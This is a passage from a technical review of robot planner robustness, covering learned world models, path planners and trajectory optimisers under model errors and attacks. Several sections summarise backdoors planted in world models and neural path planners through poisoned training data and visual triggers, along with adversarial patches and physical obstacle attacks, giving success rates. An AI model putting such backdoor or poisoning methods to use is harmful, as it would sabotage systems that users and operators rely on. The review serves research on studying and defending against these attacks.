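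Yin and colleagues changed the cross-entropy method (CEM) to draw one action and repeat it five times, keeping the models, cost functions and number of predictions the same. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. DINO-WM's failures on the Wall task fell from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes. So at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without improving the model, although given the statistical uncertainty, this lower bound could be as low as 38%.

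These avoidable failures include cases where CEM missed a good plan and cases where it exploited a model error, so the result is compatible with that of Tian and colleagues. Repeating actions can itself lead a search into bad predictions. With another planner on Push-T, 35% of the repeated movements left the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under CEM, and success fell.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that even with a perfect predictor, planning failed when the target lay beyond the end of the predicted sequence. If a robot first has to move away from its goal to get through a door, a short prediction can make the correct movement look bad.

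*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a LeWorldModel planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away on TwoRoom but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The paper attributes the difference to the planning objective rather than to prediction. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on distant goals.

### Policies trained in imagination

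*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, uses a world model to train a policy. The policy chooses actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and another network predicts the reward for each. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. While the robot is running, the finished policy maps the current latent state directly to an action, without search.

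CEM can exploit model errors each time it plans, and a longer search gives it more chances to do so. A Dreamer policy can learn to exploit these errors only during training, but what it learns stays in its weights. Dreamer normally collects new episodes as it trains, and training the model on them can correct some of its errors.

Dreamer's predictions can be too optimistic. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) took action sequences that policies had chosen inside the learned model and ran them in a simulator. Over 50 steps on four tasks, the predicted body positions drifted from those in the simulator, and the model consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave. The researchers suggest that the predicted states drift towards situations common in the training data, which in these tasks also seem to earn high rewards.

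### A patch that changes the predicted futures

An attacker can cause prediction errors on purpose. *TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) optimises a visual patch that lowers the scores of predicted futures, especially where those scores would normally be highest. The reduction has to be uneven, because lowering every score equally would leave the planner's choice unchanged. If three futures score 10, 9 and 3, subtracting 8 from only the first two makes the third look best.

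TRAP describes an observation attack, like the patches that defeat vision-language-action models, although it uses the term "backdoor". The attacker does not change the model, but needs the finished model's parameters to compute a patch, which is then added to the camera image while the system is running.

Duan and colleagues tested DreamerV3, which uses a policy trained in imagination, and TD-MPC2, which searches at run time. The table shows how much return each system lost with a random patch and with an optimised one.

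| System and task | Random patch | TRAP patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| DreamerV3, Cheetah run | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3, Walker walk | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3, Humanoid walk | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| DreamerV3, Dog run | −0.3% | 9.8% |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | −0.1% | 63.2% |
| DreamerV3, Seaquest | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| DreamerV3, Breakout | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| TD-MPC2, Cheetah run | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2, Walker walk | 1.9% | 92.4% |
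| TD-MPC2, Hopper hop | 51.2% | 99.8% |

On the two tasks tested on both systems, TD-MPC2 lost more than 90% of its return and DreamerV3 lost about 20%. TD-MPC2 may have lost more because it searches at run time, but the systems also differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the causes. The explanation based on ranking futures fits DreamerV3 less well, because its trained policy doesn't compare futures before acting.

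A random patch did almost as much damage as TRAP on Seaquest and Breakout, so those results mainly show that DreamerV3 is sensitive to any patch in those games. The paper's "attack success rate" is also easy to misread because it counts every episode with a lower return than normal. By that measure, a random patch succeeded against DreamerV3 in 48% of episodes on the Walker task without lowering the average return.

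### World models poisoned before release

Riaño and colleagues planted backdoors in world models. The attacker alters a model before publishing it, and a user then plans with it using CEM or trains a Dreamer policy in it with clean data. Unlike backdoors in ordinary reinforcement learning, this attack requires no access to the user's training.

The poisoned model maps any image containing the trigger to one latent state that the attacker chose. For Dreamer, the attacker changes the model's predictions from that state so that the desired action keeps the situation stable and every other action leads to a low-value state. A policy trained in the model learns to choose the desired action in that state, even though the trigger never appears in its training. For CEM, the attacker simulates the search while poisoning the model and adjusts the model until the plan that CEM selects begins with the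 desired action.

The table gives success rates for CEM on LeWorldModel and returns for DreamerV3.

| Controller and task | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CEM, Reacher | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| CEM, TwoRoom | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| CEM, Push-T | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| CEM, Cube | 72% | 67% | 25% |
| DreamerV3, Walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 |
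| DreamerV3, Cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 |
| DreamerV3, Quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| DreamerV3, Walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 |

The trigger did little harm to clean models. In a separate comparison, a clean Walker policy scored 940 with and without it. Replacing the poisoned model with a clean one would therefore remove this weakness, whereas TRAP works against models that nobody has tampered with.

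The CEM attack depends on how the planner chooses actions. On Reacher, the robot closely followed the attacker's target on 95% of triggered steps, but on none when the poisoning left out the step that simulates CEM. Changing the number of candidates or iterations in the user's planner gave little protection.

Further training on clean data weakened the attacker's control of CEM on Reacher, but CEM still succeeded only 8% of the time when the trigger was present. Much stronger retraining removed the backdoor from DreamerV3's Walker model but cut the normal return to about 670. Three of four poisoned models looked normal in tests on clean data. A detector that blended incoming images with clean ones found the triggers perfectly at first, but did no better than chance after the attackers adapted the backdoor. All these experiments were in simulation, and none used a trigger photographed by a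 real camera.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A common defence against exploited errors is to train several world models separately, as an ensemble, and penalise action sequences for which their predictions differ. If one model greatly underestimates the cost of sequence D in the example above, the others may not, in which case the planner penalises D. MOPO, an offline reinforcement-learning method that *World Models* (2026) describes, similarly subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward. On Wall, penalising disagreement among five models raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.61, a smaller gain than the round-trip check achieved.

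Disagreement within an ensemble gives little warning of a mistake that all its models make. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three predictors for DINO-WM on Push-T and then made the simulated floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, but disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times normal. A harmless change in lighting raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

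The predictors barely used the block's past motion, which would have revealed the slippery floor. Replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one changed their error by less than 3%. The released DINO-WM model also ignored the motion, so the three predictors' short training does not fully explain the result. Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied ensembles would not solve the problem unless the models used past motion.

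Disagreement was more useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the position error was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 after 15 predicted steps. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement in Dreamer's model shrank as predictions drifted towards familiar states, even while the true error grew. If a robot also uses such a model to check safety, a dangerous movement can pass the check. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure a predictive safety illusion.

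Uncertainty can also be a poor measure of danger, because a robot may be very uncertain about an empty room and quite certain about a wall it is about to hit. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot moving among obstacles that its sensors could not fully observe. Penalising uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34% over 200 episodes. The increase could partly be chance, but the penalty clearly did not provide the intended protection. Penalising short predicted distances to obstacles reduced the rate to 1%, and a separate network trained on past collisions reduced it to 14%. Wang limits the conclusion to partly observed settings.

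### What replanning can repair

Replanning lets the robot correct a bad plan after seeing its results. In Yin and colleagues' tests of DINO-WM and a related model on Wall and PointMaze, standard CEM had failed 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan but only 33 after its third. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, where the related model's failures fell from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. A navigating robot can often turn back after a wrong move, but a badly pushed block may be harder to reposition.

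Replanning also cannot correct a model that keeps making the same mistake, but comparing the model's predictions with new observations can reveal the problem. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment, the gap between the two rose to 2.08 times its normal size. However, the error shows up only after the robot has moved, which may be too late to prevent a collision.

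## Search-based and sampling-based path planners

Path planners that search an explicit map avoid a world model's prediction errors, because they check each movement for collisions before accepting it. They can still fail if the map is wrong or if time runs out before they find a path.

### How A* searches a grid

A* divides a map into cells and looks for the cheapest series of steps from the start to the goal. For each cell n that it reaches, it calculates

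f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the lowest cost of any route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest f. Suppose every step costs 1. A cell 3 steps from the start with an estimated 4 steps to go has f = 3 + 4 = 7. A cell 5 steps from the start with an estimated 1 step to go has f = 5 + 1 = 6, so A* continues from the second cell.

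If h never overestimates, A* finds the lowest-cost route. When it selects the goal, every other waiting cell has an f at least as high as the cost of the route it has found, so no route through those cells can have a lower cost. If A* runs out of cells before it reaches the goal, the grid contains no route.

Both guarantees apply only to the grid, so A* can miss a route that exists in the room. A robot 50 cm wide driving through a 60 cm gap must keep its centre within a strip 10 cm wide. If the cells are 20 cm wide and the software blocks every cell that contains a forbidden position, the gap is closed and A* finds no route. With 5 cm cells lined up with the gap, at least one lane of cells stays open.

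### One false obstacle

Szvoren and colleagues measured how much a single false obstacle in the cost map can delay a robot that uses A*. Their attack program ran A* once for each position on the original route, with an obstacle at that position. It then kept the obstacle that made the new route longest. If L is the length of the shortest route and L(x) is its length with an obstacle at x, the attack looks for the x that maximises

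L(x) − L

In a simulated warehouse, a wheeled TurtleBot 3 drove to each of 23 destinations three times with an attack that made obstacles appear and three times without it. The attack delayed the robot by an average of 17.8 seconds, or 36%. Most of the obstacles were in narrow aisles or at corners. The attack program searched while the robot was driving, and 8.7% of the attacks failed because the obstacle appeared too late or in a poor position.

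On a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the effect depended on the layout:

| Layout | Average delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86% |
| T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 10% |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 2% |

The obstacle in the tunnel forced the robot onto a completely different route, but in the turn another route was almost as fast. The 0.23-second delay could also be normal variation, since the robot made only three runs with the attack and three without.

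The robot's path was still optimal for the false map, so we can learn little about A* itself from these results. The quantity L(x) − L depends on the map, so any planner that always finds the shortest route would take an equally long detour. A* is deterministic, so an attacker can easily predict its route, but the same is true of other deterministic planners. Szvoren and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the environment as well as the algorithm's design, but they did not test another route planner. They also did not test the more dangerous reverse case, in which an attacker erases a real obstacle from the map and the robot plans a path through it.

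### Random postures instead of a grid

A fine grid is impractical for an arm with many joints, so sampling-based planners test random postures. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) starts with a single posture and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random posture.
2. Find the nearest posture already in the tree.
3. Take a small step from there towards the random posture.
4. Add the new posture to the tree if the step causes no collision.

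A tree-based planner stops when its tree reaches the goal or time runs out. A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) first samples many postures and discards those that collide. It then connects neighbouring postures wherever the straight line between them is free of collisions, and searches the resulting network for a route, for example with A*. Neither method has to start from a complete trajectory, unlike the gradient-based planners that Vemprala and Kapoor attacked.

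Plain RRT and PRM usually return paths longer than necessary. PRM* tries more connections as its network grows, so its best path approaches the shortest possible one. BKPIECE grows trees from both the start and the goal and concentrates on the regions it has explored least.

RRT and PRM are probabilistically complete. If there is a path with some free space all around it, the probability of finding a path approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. To see why this holds for PRM, cover such a path with K regions, small enough that a free straight line joins any posture in one region to any posture in the next. If each region fills at least a fraction v of configuration space, the probability that n samples leave any region empty is at most

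K·(1 − v)ⁿ

With K = 10 and v = 1/10,000, this is about 0.0005 after 100,000 samples. However, v is unknown in practice. If 100,000 samples produce no path, there may be none, or the path may run through regions much smaller than 1/10,000 of the space. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) note in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* that these planners would need infinitely many samples to guarantee that no path exists. A* on a finite grid always reaches an answer, but the grid limits how accurate that answer is.

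### Narrow passages

If a planner needs a sample inside a passage that fills a fraction v of configuration space, n uniform samples all miss it with probability

(1 − v)ⁿ

For v = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, the chance that no sample lands in the passage is 37%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 46,000 samples. The formula is a simplification, because a PRM connection can sometimes cross a short passage without a sample inside it, and an RRT can enter a passage while growing towards a sample on the other side.

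Passages get much harder to find as the number of joints increases. Suppose a passage allows each joint a tenth of its normal range. With two joints it fills 1% of the space, but with seven it fills only one ten-millionth. Even at a million samples a second, a five-second search would miss the seven-joint passage 61% of the time.

An obstacle can make a sampling planner fail by narrowing a passage without closing it. If the obstacle halves the range available to each of seven joints, the passage's volume shrinks by a factor of 2⁷ = 128, and the planner needs about 128 times as many samples to find it. With A* on a fixed grid, a longer search doesn't help if the grid doesn't contain the passage.

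### Blocked paths and blind spots

Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners*, studied two ways to attack planners with real obstacles. In a planner-failure attack, small changes to the surroundings prevent the planner from finding a valid path. In a blind-spot attack, an obstacle is out of the sensors' view, so the planner returns a path that is collision-free on its map but hits the obstacle. According to Szvoren and colleagues, the attacks raised failure rates to as much as 95% and collision rates to as much as 90%.

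A planner-failure attack makes the search harder or impossible even when the map is accurate, whereas a blind-spot attack works because the map is incomplete, so a better search algorithm would not help against it.

Suppose a cereal box hides part of a counter from a robot's camera. If the software treats the hidden space as free, the arm may hit a glass behind the box. If it treats the space as occupied, the planner may find no path to a cup that the arm could safely reach. Moving the camera behind the box would help in both cases but would take time.

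### Five small boxes

Wu and colleagues' planner-failure attack repeatedly runs a planner to test possible obstacle positions. Tang and colleagues' method does not need to run the target planner. They sample 15,000 collision-free postures and record which parts of the workspace the arm occupies most often, giving more weight to postures with good clearance and freedom of movement. They then place boxes to cover as much of this frequently used space as possible.

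They tested both attacks on a simulated seven-joint Franka arm in three scenes. Each path planner made 500 attempts per setting, each limited to five seconds. They also tested the vision-language-action policies OpenVLA and π0.5, which do not search for a path. The table gives success rates, with the range across the three scenes for the path planners.

| Planner or policy | 5 random boxes | 5 boxes, Wu's attack | 3 boxes, Tang's attack | 5 boxes, Tang's attack |
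|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RRT | 84–94% | 49–54% | 32–65% | 0% |
| PRM* | 75–99% | 49–75% | 39–61% | 0% |
| BKPIECE | 73–93% | 40–53% | 22–55% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 52% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

Random boxes had little effect. RRT, for example, succeeded 88% of the time in the first scene with one random box and 85% with five, so most of those failures probably had other causes, though the study has no test without boxes to confirm this. Blocking a path planner completely took an average of 39 to 93 random boxes, compared with 9 to 18 placed by Wu and colleagues' method and fewer than 5 placed by Tang and colleagues' method.

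Wu and colleagues' attack caused a lower failure rate in Tang and colleagues' tests than the 95% originally reported. Tang and colleagues point out that the earlier work required the gripper to reach an exact pose, whereas their tests accepted any pose in a region. This is one possible reason for the difference, because a larger goal gives the planner more possible paths. They also argue that an attack tuned on one planner blocks the paths that planner usually finds but leaves others open.

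No path planner is clearly the most robust. With three boxes placed by Tang and colleagues' method, PRM* did best in two scenes and RRT in the third. BKPIECE did worst in two scenes, but in those scenes it also had a slightly lower success rate than the other planners with random boxes.

The boxes also reduced the clearance along successful paths. For BKPIECE in the third scene, going from one box to three lowered the estimated clearance by 48%. The average planning time rose from 0.55 to 2.07 seconds, and the success rate fell from 81% to 55%. This pattern fits the narrow-passage explanation.

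The learned policies failed in some settings where the path planners often succeeded. With five boxes placed by Wu and colleagues' method, RRT found a path in about half its attempts, while both policies always failed. The paper does not report whether the policies faced the same scenes as RRT, so the comparison is only suggestive. Both policies succeeded about half the time with five random boxes, so unfamiliar boxes in view cannot fully explain the failures. The policies may have learned too little about how to get around obstacles.

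Tang and colleagues also tried their attack on a real seven-joint Rokae arm that planned with a map built from depth-camera data. With one box, the planner could still find a path, though a narrower one. With three or five boxes, it consistently failed to find a path in time, and the arm stopped safely. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the test shows that the attack can work on hardware but not how often it does.

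### Out of time or impossible?

The success rates help to distinguish timeouts from impossible tasks. If the boxes are in the same positions in every attempt, a single success proves that a path exists, so any failures in that setting are due to the planner. With three boxes placed by Tang and colleagues' method, every planner succeeded at least 22% of the time, so on that assumption the failures came from the planners' limited search.

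More time should help in such cases. RRT succeeded in 32% of attempts with three boxes in the first scene. If attempts are independent, at least one in ten would find a path 98% of the time, and all ten would take at most 50 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for an arm that is standing still, but not for a robot that has to react to people.

The zero success rate with five boxes probably means that the boxes blocked every path, but an extremely narrow passage could produce the same result. Each planner searched each scene for about 40 minutes in total, over 500 five-second attempts. If a path exists and the boxes did not move between attempts, 500 failures mean that a five-second attempt probably finds it less than 0.6% of the time.

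Some failures may also have had causes other than timeouts or impossible tasks. With one random box in the first scene, BKPIECE failed 23% of the time and took 0.50 seconds on average. Tang and colleagues say they recorded each failure as five seconds, but the failures alone would then have raised the average to at least 1.15 seconds. Some attempts must therefore have ended early or been left out of the average. With five boxes placed by Tang and colleagues' method, every planner averaged at least 4.7 seconds, so most of those attempts did run out of time.

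Another option is to sample more postures near obstacles, where narrow passages are. Rath and colleagues did this with a PRM that used Gaussian sampling. Although they work on proofs of infeasibility, they chose their test cases by running this planner for 30 minutes on each problem and assuming that no path existed if it found none.

### Proving that no path exists

Proving that no path exists requires a closed surface in configuration space that separates the start from the goal and consists entirely of colliding postures. Every path would have to cross this surface and so collide, just as every route on a flat map would have to cross an unbroken wall around the goal.

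*Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) describes a program that looks for such a surface while a PRM searches for a path. The program divides the PRM's samples into those the PRM can connect to the start or the goal and the rest, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The boundary between the groups is a candidate surface. The program breaks this surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions. If it finds collision-free postures, it gives them to the PRM as new samples and trains the classifier again. Given enough time, the combined method finds either a path or a proof that none exists.

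Rath and colleagues instead trace the boundaries of the obstacles in configuration space and check whether they separate the start from the goal. Their method also identifies the obstacles responsible, which a robot could then try to move. The table gives average times for problems with no path.

| Robot | Li and Dantam | Rath and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four joints | – | 2.6–6.8 s |
| Five joints, Universal arm | 8.4 s | 82 s |
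| Five joints, PackBot arm | 22 s | 254–261 s |
| Six joints | 58–59 s | Out of memory |

The two studies used different computers and scenes, so the times are only roughly comparable. Neither produced a proof for a seven-joint arm like the Franka, although Li and Dantam expected more powerful graphics processors to make this feasible.

A proof that no path exists can also be wrong if the method examines the space too coarsely. In one of Rath and colleagues' tests, tripling the spacing between examined points made their method report that no path existed when there was one. Finer spacing reduces this risk but needs more time and memory.

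Infeasibility can be proved without a complete description of the obstacles. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025) first marks the whole configuration space as free, then adds colliding postures until they separate the start from the goal.

Engineers can also settle for a weaker answer than proof that no path exists. Li and Dantam note that if a planner samples postures in a fixed pattern and finds no path, either none exists or the only paths run through narrow passages. A robot with imprecise motors might be better off avoiding those passages anyway.

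### Backdoors in neural path planners

Neural path planners use a network to reduce searching. The network may choose where an RRT samples next, or replace h, the estimate of the remaining distance in A*. This can save time, but a learned h may overestimate, in which case A* no longer guarantees the shortest route. The network can also contain a backdoor, whereas the classical versions have no trained component in which to hide one.

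Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, planted backdoors in both search-based and sampling-based neural planners. When a small trigger shape was present on the map, the planner led the robot to a wrong place, trapped it in one area, made it visit certain places or made it waste energy by moving back and forth. They planted the backdoors either by controlling the training objective or by only adding poisoned examples to the training data, and found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough. These planners learn from demonstrated paths, so poisoned examples work much as they do in behaviour cloning.

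The table shows how often the backdoor worked on maps that the planner had not seen in training, averaged over the four behaviours.

| Planner and maps | Attacker controls training | Attacker poisons data |
|---|---:|---:|
| RRT, artificial 2D maps | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| RRT, drone images | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| RRT, artificial 3D maps | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| A*, artificial 2D maps | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| A*, drone images | 97.1% | 94.4% |

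Without the trigger, paths were at most 3.2% longer on average than those of a clean planner, and the search took at most 6.9% more steps. An engineer would be unlikely to notice the difference. Square, circular and triangular triggers worked about equally well.

After further training on clean data, one of the backdoors still worked 85% to 92% of the time. Xiong and Jagannathan could reconstruct the trigger by searching for a shape that caused the harmful behaviour, but only if they knew which behaviour to look for. When they searched for the wrong behaviour, no clear trigger appeared.

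Collision checks would not reliably reveal these backdoors, because the attackers trained the planners to avoid obstacles while misbehaving. Comparing the planner's path with one from ordinary A* might work better. The maps in these experiments have only 64 by 64 cells, so A* could search them quickly, and the comparison could reveal a path that was much too long. Xiong and Jagannathan did not test this check. It would be much harder to apply to an arm with many joints, and their experiments did not cover planning in an arm's configuration space.

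Mixing in uniform samples can preserve an RRT's chance of finding a path when its network suggests bad samples. If a tenth of the samples are uniform, the probability that n samples all miss a passage occupying a fraction v of the sampling space is at most (1 − v/10)ⁿ, so the planner needs up to ten times as many samples as with uniform sampling alone. The network can still lead the search to a harmful path first.

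### Checking the map

Comparing the map with current sensor readings could expose some false obstacles. The TurtleBot in Szvoren and colleagues' simulation had a laser scanner that covered all directions, so once it had a direct view of the supposed obstacle, it could have detected that the floor was clear, removed the obstacle from the map and planned again. The researchers did not test this defence, and by then the robot might already have started its detour. The check would also fail if the attacker could change the laser readings or restore the false obstacle after every update.

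A sudden increase in route length is another possible warning sign. It would be easy to notice in the tunnel, where the attack nearly doubled the travel time, but not in the turn, where it did little harm. Real obstacles also cause long detours, so the robot should check the suspicious part of the map rather than ignore the obstacle.

A planner can fail even when its map is accurate on average. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that defeated two planners in a driving simulator. They found inputs that scored very well on standard measures of perception quality but still caused planning failures. These inputs were isolated among the possible inputs, so random tests could easily miss them. A small error in a doorway can matter more than a large one in an empty corner, so map checks should concentrate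 on places where the planned path has little clearance.

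## Trajectory optimisation, predictive control and safety filters

A trajectory optimiser can fail even when its map is accurate and a collision-free path exists. Its starting path may run through an obstacle, and it improves that path only by small changes that reduce an objective function. The search ends when no small change reduces the function further, even if the path is unsafe.

### A path stuck inside an obstacle

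The cost function in trajectory optimisation usually combines a smoothness penalty with a collision penalty that changes when an obstacle moves, as in the planners that Vemprala and Kapoor attacked.

Suppose a robot's goal is straight ahead, and the planner can choose only y, the distance in metres by which the robot swerves left halfway there (negative values mean right). An obstacle sits exactly on the straight path, and the cost is

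y² + 10·e^(−y⁴)

The first term penalises the detour and the other penalises the collision. The collision term is almost flat near y = 0 because all paths through the middle of the obstacle are about equally bad. The total penalty is 10 for the straight path and only 2.2 for a path that swerves 1.38 m to either side. But within 22 cm of the straight path, moving outwards raises the detour term faster than it lowers the collision term, so an optimiser that starts there moves the path back towards the obstacle's centre with every step. The straight path is a local minimum, which means that its penalty is lower than that of neighbouring paths but not the lowest overall. If the obstacle is moved half a metre to the left, the same optimiser moves the path to the right and gets around it.

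Vemprala and Kapoor mapped this effect by placing a single obstacle at each position on a grid in turn and running a gradient-based planner each time. The planner failed at some positions because the gradients were ambiguous, and at others it found a path but needed many more iterations.

Planners can also get stuck in local minima without an attacker. *Fast planner*, one of the two drone planners in those experiments, is prone to this and to long detours, according to *MMH-Planner* (2026), which proposes a competing method.

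### Why some problems take so long

An optimiser can also be too slow to be useful. Near a minimum, the cost function curves upwards more steeply in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When κ is high, the function forms a long, narrow valley, where a step short enough to avoid overshooting the steep sides makes little progress along the floor.

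On a quadratic cost, gradient descent with the best fixed step multiplies the worst-case error at each step by

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

With κ = 10, this factor is 0.818, and cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 35 steps. With κ = 1,000, the factor is 0.998, and the same reduction takes about 3,450 steps. If each step takes a tenth of a millisecond, planning takes 3.5 ms in the first case and 345 ms in the second. A drone that replans every 100 ms can't wait 345 ms for a plan.

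Many planners use quasi-Newton methods, which estimate the curvature as they run and usually work better in narrow valleys. Both planners that Vemprala and Kapoor tested use such methods, so the step counts above illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how long those planners would take.

### An adversary that keeps moving

Vemprala and Kapoor's adversary is a second robot that tries to raise the condition number of the target's optimisation problem. It has no access to the target's cost function and so can't compute that number. It watches how sharply the target turns, assumes that sharp turns indicate a sensitive problem, and positions itself to provoke more of them. It knows the map and the target's position, and never moves faster than the target.

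The tests covered Loco planner, which describes trajectories with polynomials, and Fast planner, which uses smooth curves called B-splines. In a sparse map, the adversary increased the number of iterations but rarely caused a collision. The table shows results from 100 trials per setting in a dense map. BFGS, L-BFGS and SLSQP are the optimisation methods. The conservative settings give collisions more weight.

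| Planner | Settings | Success, no adversary | Success, adversary | Hit the map | Hit the adversary |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

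Even with the conservative settings, the planners failed about half the time under attack. The adversary mostly caused collisions with the map rather than with itself. The randomly moving robot described earlier caused far fewer failures.

The iteration counts compare planning with and without the adversary, but don't cover the random robot. In one sample trial, Loco used more iterations than its attack-free maximum in 40% of replanning steps, and Fast did so in 30%. A planner with a time limit based on normal operation would not have finished in those steps.

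The experiment does not establish that the condition number caused the collisions. The number sometimes rose very high in Loco during attacks, but Vemprala and Kapoor acknowledge that the adversary could also have trapped the planners in local minima. The simulated target moved at constant speed, so it couldn't stop when planning failed, as a real drone often can. For example, the planner in *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025) makes an emergency stop if replanning fails and a collision is close, then tries again.

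Iterative optimisation may also not be the whole problem. In *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (2019), a robot disguised as an obstacle learns how another robot avoids obstacles, then uses its predictions to steer that robot into a trap. The attack requires predictable avoidance behaviour, but not an optimiser that converges slowly.

### Problems that break the solver

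In a later paper, *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022), a neural network reads a traffic sign and outputs the equations that a car's speed planner must satisfy. If the matrix in those equations becomes singular, its condition number is infinite and the solver returns undefined values instead of a speed.

Wong and colleagues had access to the network's parameters but changed only the image of the sign. Their best attack broke the speed planner in 100% of tests. An attack that only pushed the condition number upwards never broke this planner, because the number stalled at values that were high but left the problem solvable. A badly conditioned problem therefore does not necessarily crash a solver, though it may slow it down.

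The defence raises the matrix's smallest singular values until the condition number is below a chosen bound. With bounds from 2 to 200, no attack succeeded. However, the solver then works on slightly different equations, and the solution can change a lot if the original matrix was close to singular. A car could then receive a speed that is a valid number but wrong for the sign.

### Perception errors that score well

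An optimiser can also find a good solution to the wrong problem. Sadeghi and colleagues constructed perception errors in a driving simulator that were small enough for the nuScenes detection score to remain high. This standard measure combines missed objects with errors in position, orientation and other properties.

The search first hides a vehicle from the planner for long enough to cause a collision. It then restores as many detections as it can, with small position and orientation errors, while still causing the crash. An optimisation-based planner turning left crashed after one missed detection out of 384, with an average position error of 12 cm. When overtaking, it crashed after two missed detections out of 341. The errors occurred when the other vehicle was close, whereas the score averages over the whole drive.

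Before the attack, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical perception errors per scenario. Most of the attacks nevertheless scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results. Under a statistical model of the detector, the individual errors were also fairly likely. The total probability of such errors could still be low, because small random changes usually made the failure disappear, but they could not estimate it.

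A path-following planner that does not optimise whole trajectories also crashed, but only after 35 to 63 missed detections. The two planners drove in different scenarios, so the difference may be due to how hard the scenarios were.

Vemprala and Kapoor suggested planners that choose from a fixed set of paths as an alternative to iterative ones. These planners may avoid slow convergence, but an error in the vehicle's reported position still changes which path they rate best. *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2023) tested one from a real shuttle programme, which generates parallel tracks and picks the one with the lowest weighted cost. In simulated overtaking, it succeeded in 51.6% of runs normally and in 24% when the car's reported position was 20 to 25 cm off to the side. Collisions rose from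 4.6% to 24%. With an error of one metre, it never succeeded.

### When predictive control has no valid plan

Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every control step. CEM and MPPI, described earlier with learned world models, do this by sampling, but many controllers use a hand-built model of the robot and a gradient-based solver. The solver searches for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function while satisfying the model, the motor limits and the required distances from obstacles. Sometimes no sequence meets all these conditions, which makes the problem infeasible.

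A controller can cause this by not planning far enough ahead. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, can brake at up to 1 m/s² and plans one second ahead. It needs 2 m to stop, so it cannot stop before a wall 1.9 m away. Yet braking at only 0.2 m/s² keeps it from passing the wall within that second, so the plan is valid. A later planning step will then have no solution.

One remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns a set of such states and computes a manoeuvre to abort safely when needed. In simulation, this computation finished within the 5 ms time step in all but one of 423 cases.

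A wrong model has similar effects. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop instead of 2 m. In *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025), model errors made a standard arm controller infeasible in every run. A robust version, which leaves room for those errors, took roughly twice as long to compute, though still less than 33 ms. It also moved the arm more slowly as the assumed uncertainty grew.

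### Plans that arrive late

A valid plan is no use to a robot if it arrives too late. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) timed 28,131 solves for a simulated car that replanned every 100 ms, then repeated the tests with a limit on solver time.

| Solver-time limit | Median | 99th percentile | Longest |
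|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 28.4 ms | 1.08 s | 5.74 s |
| 90 ms | 28.5 ms | 96 ms | 104 ms |

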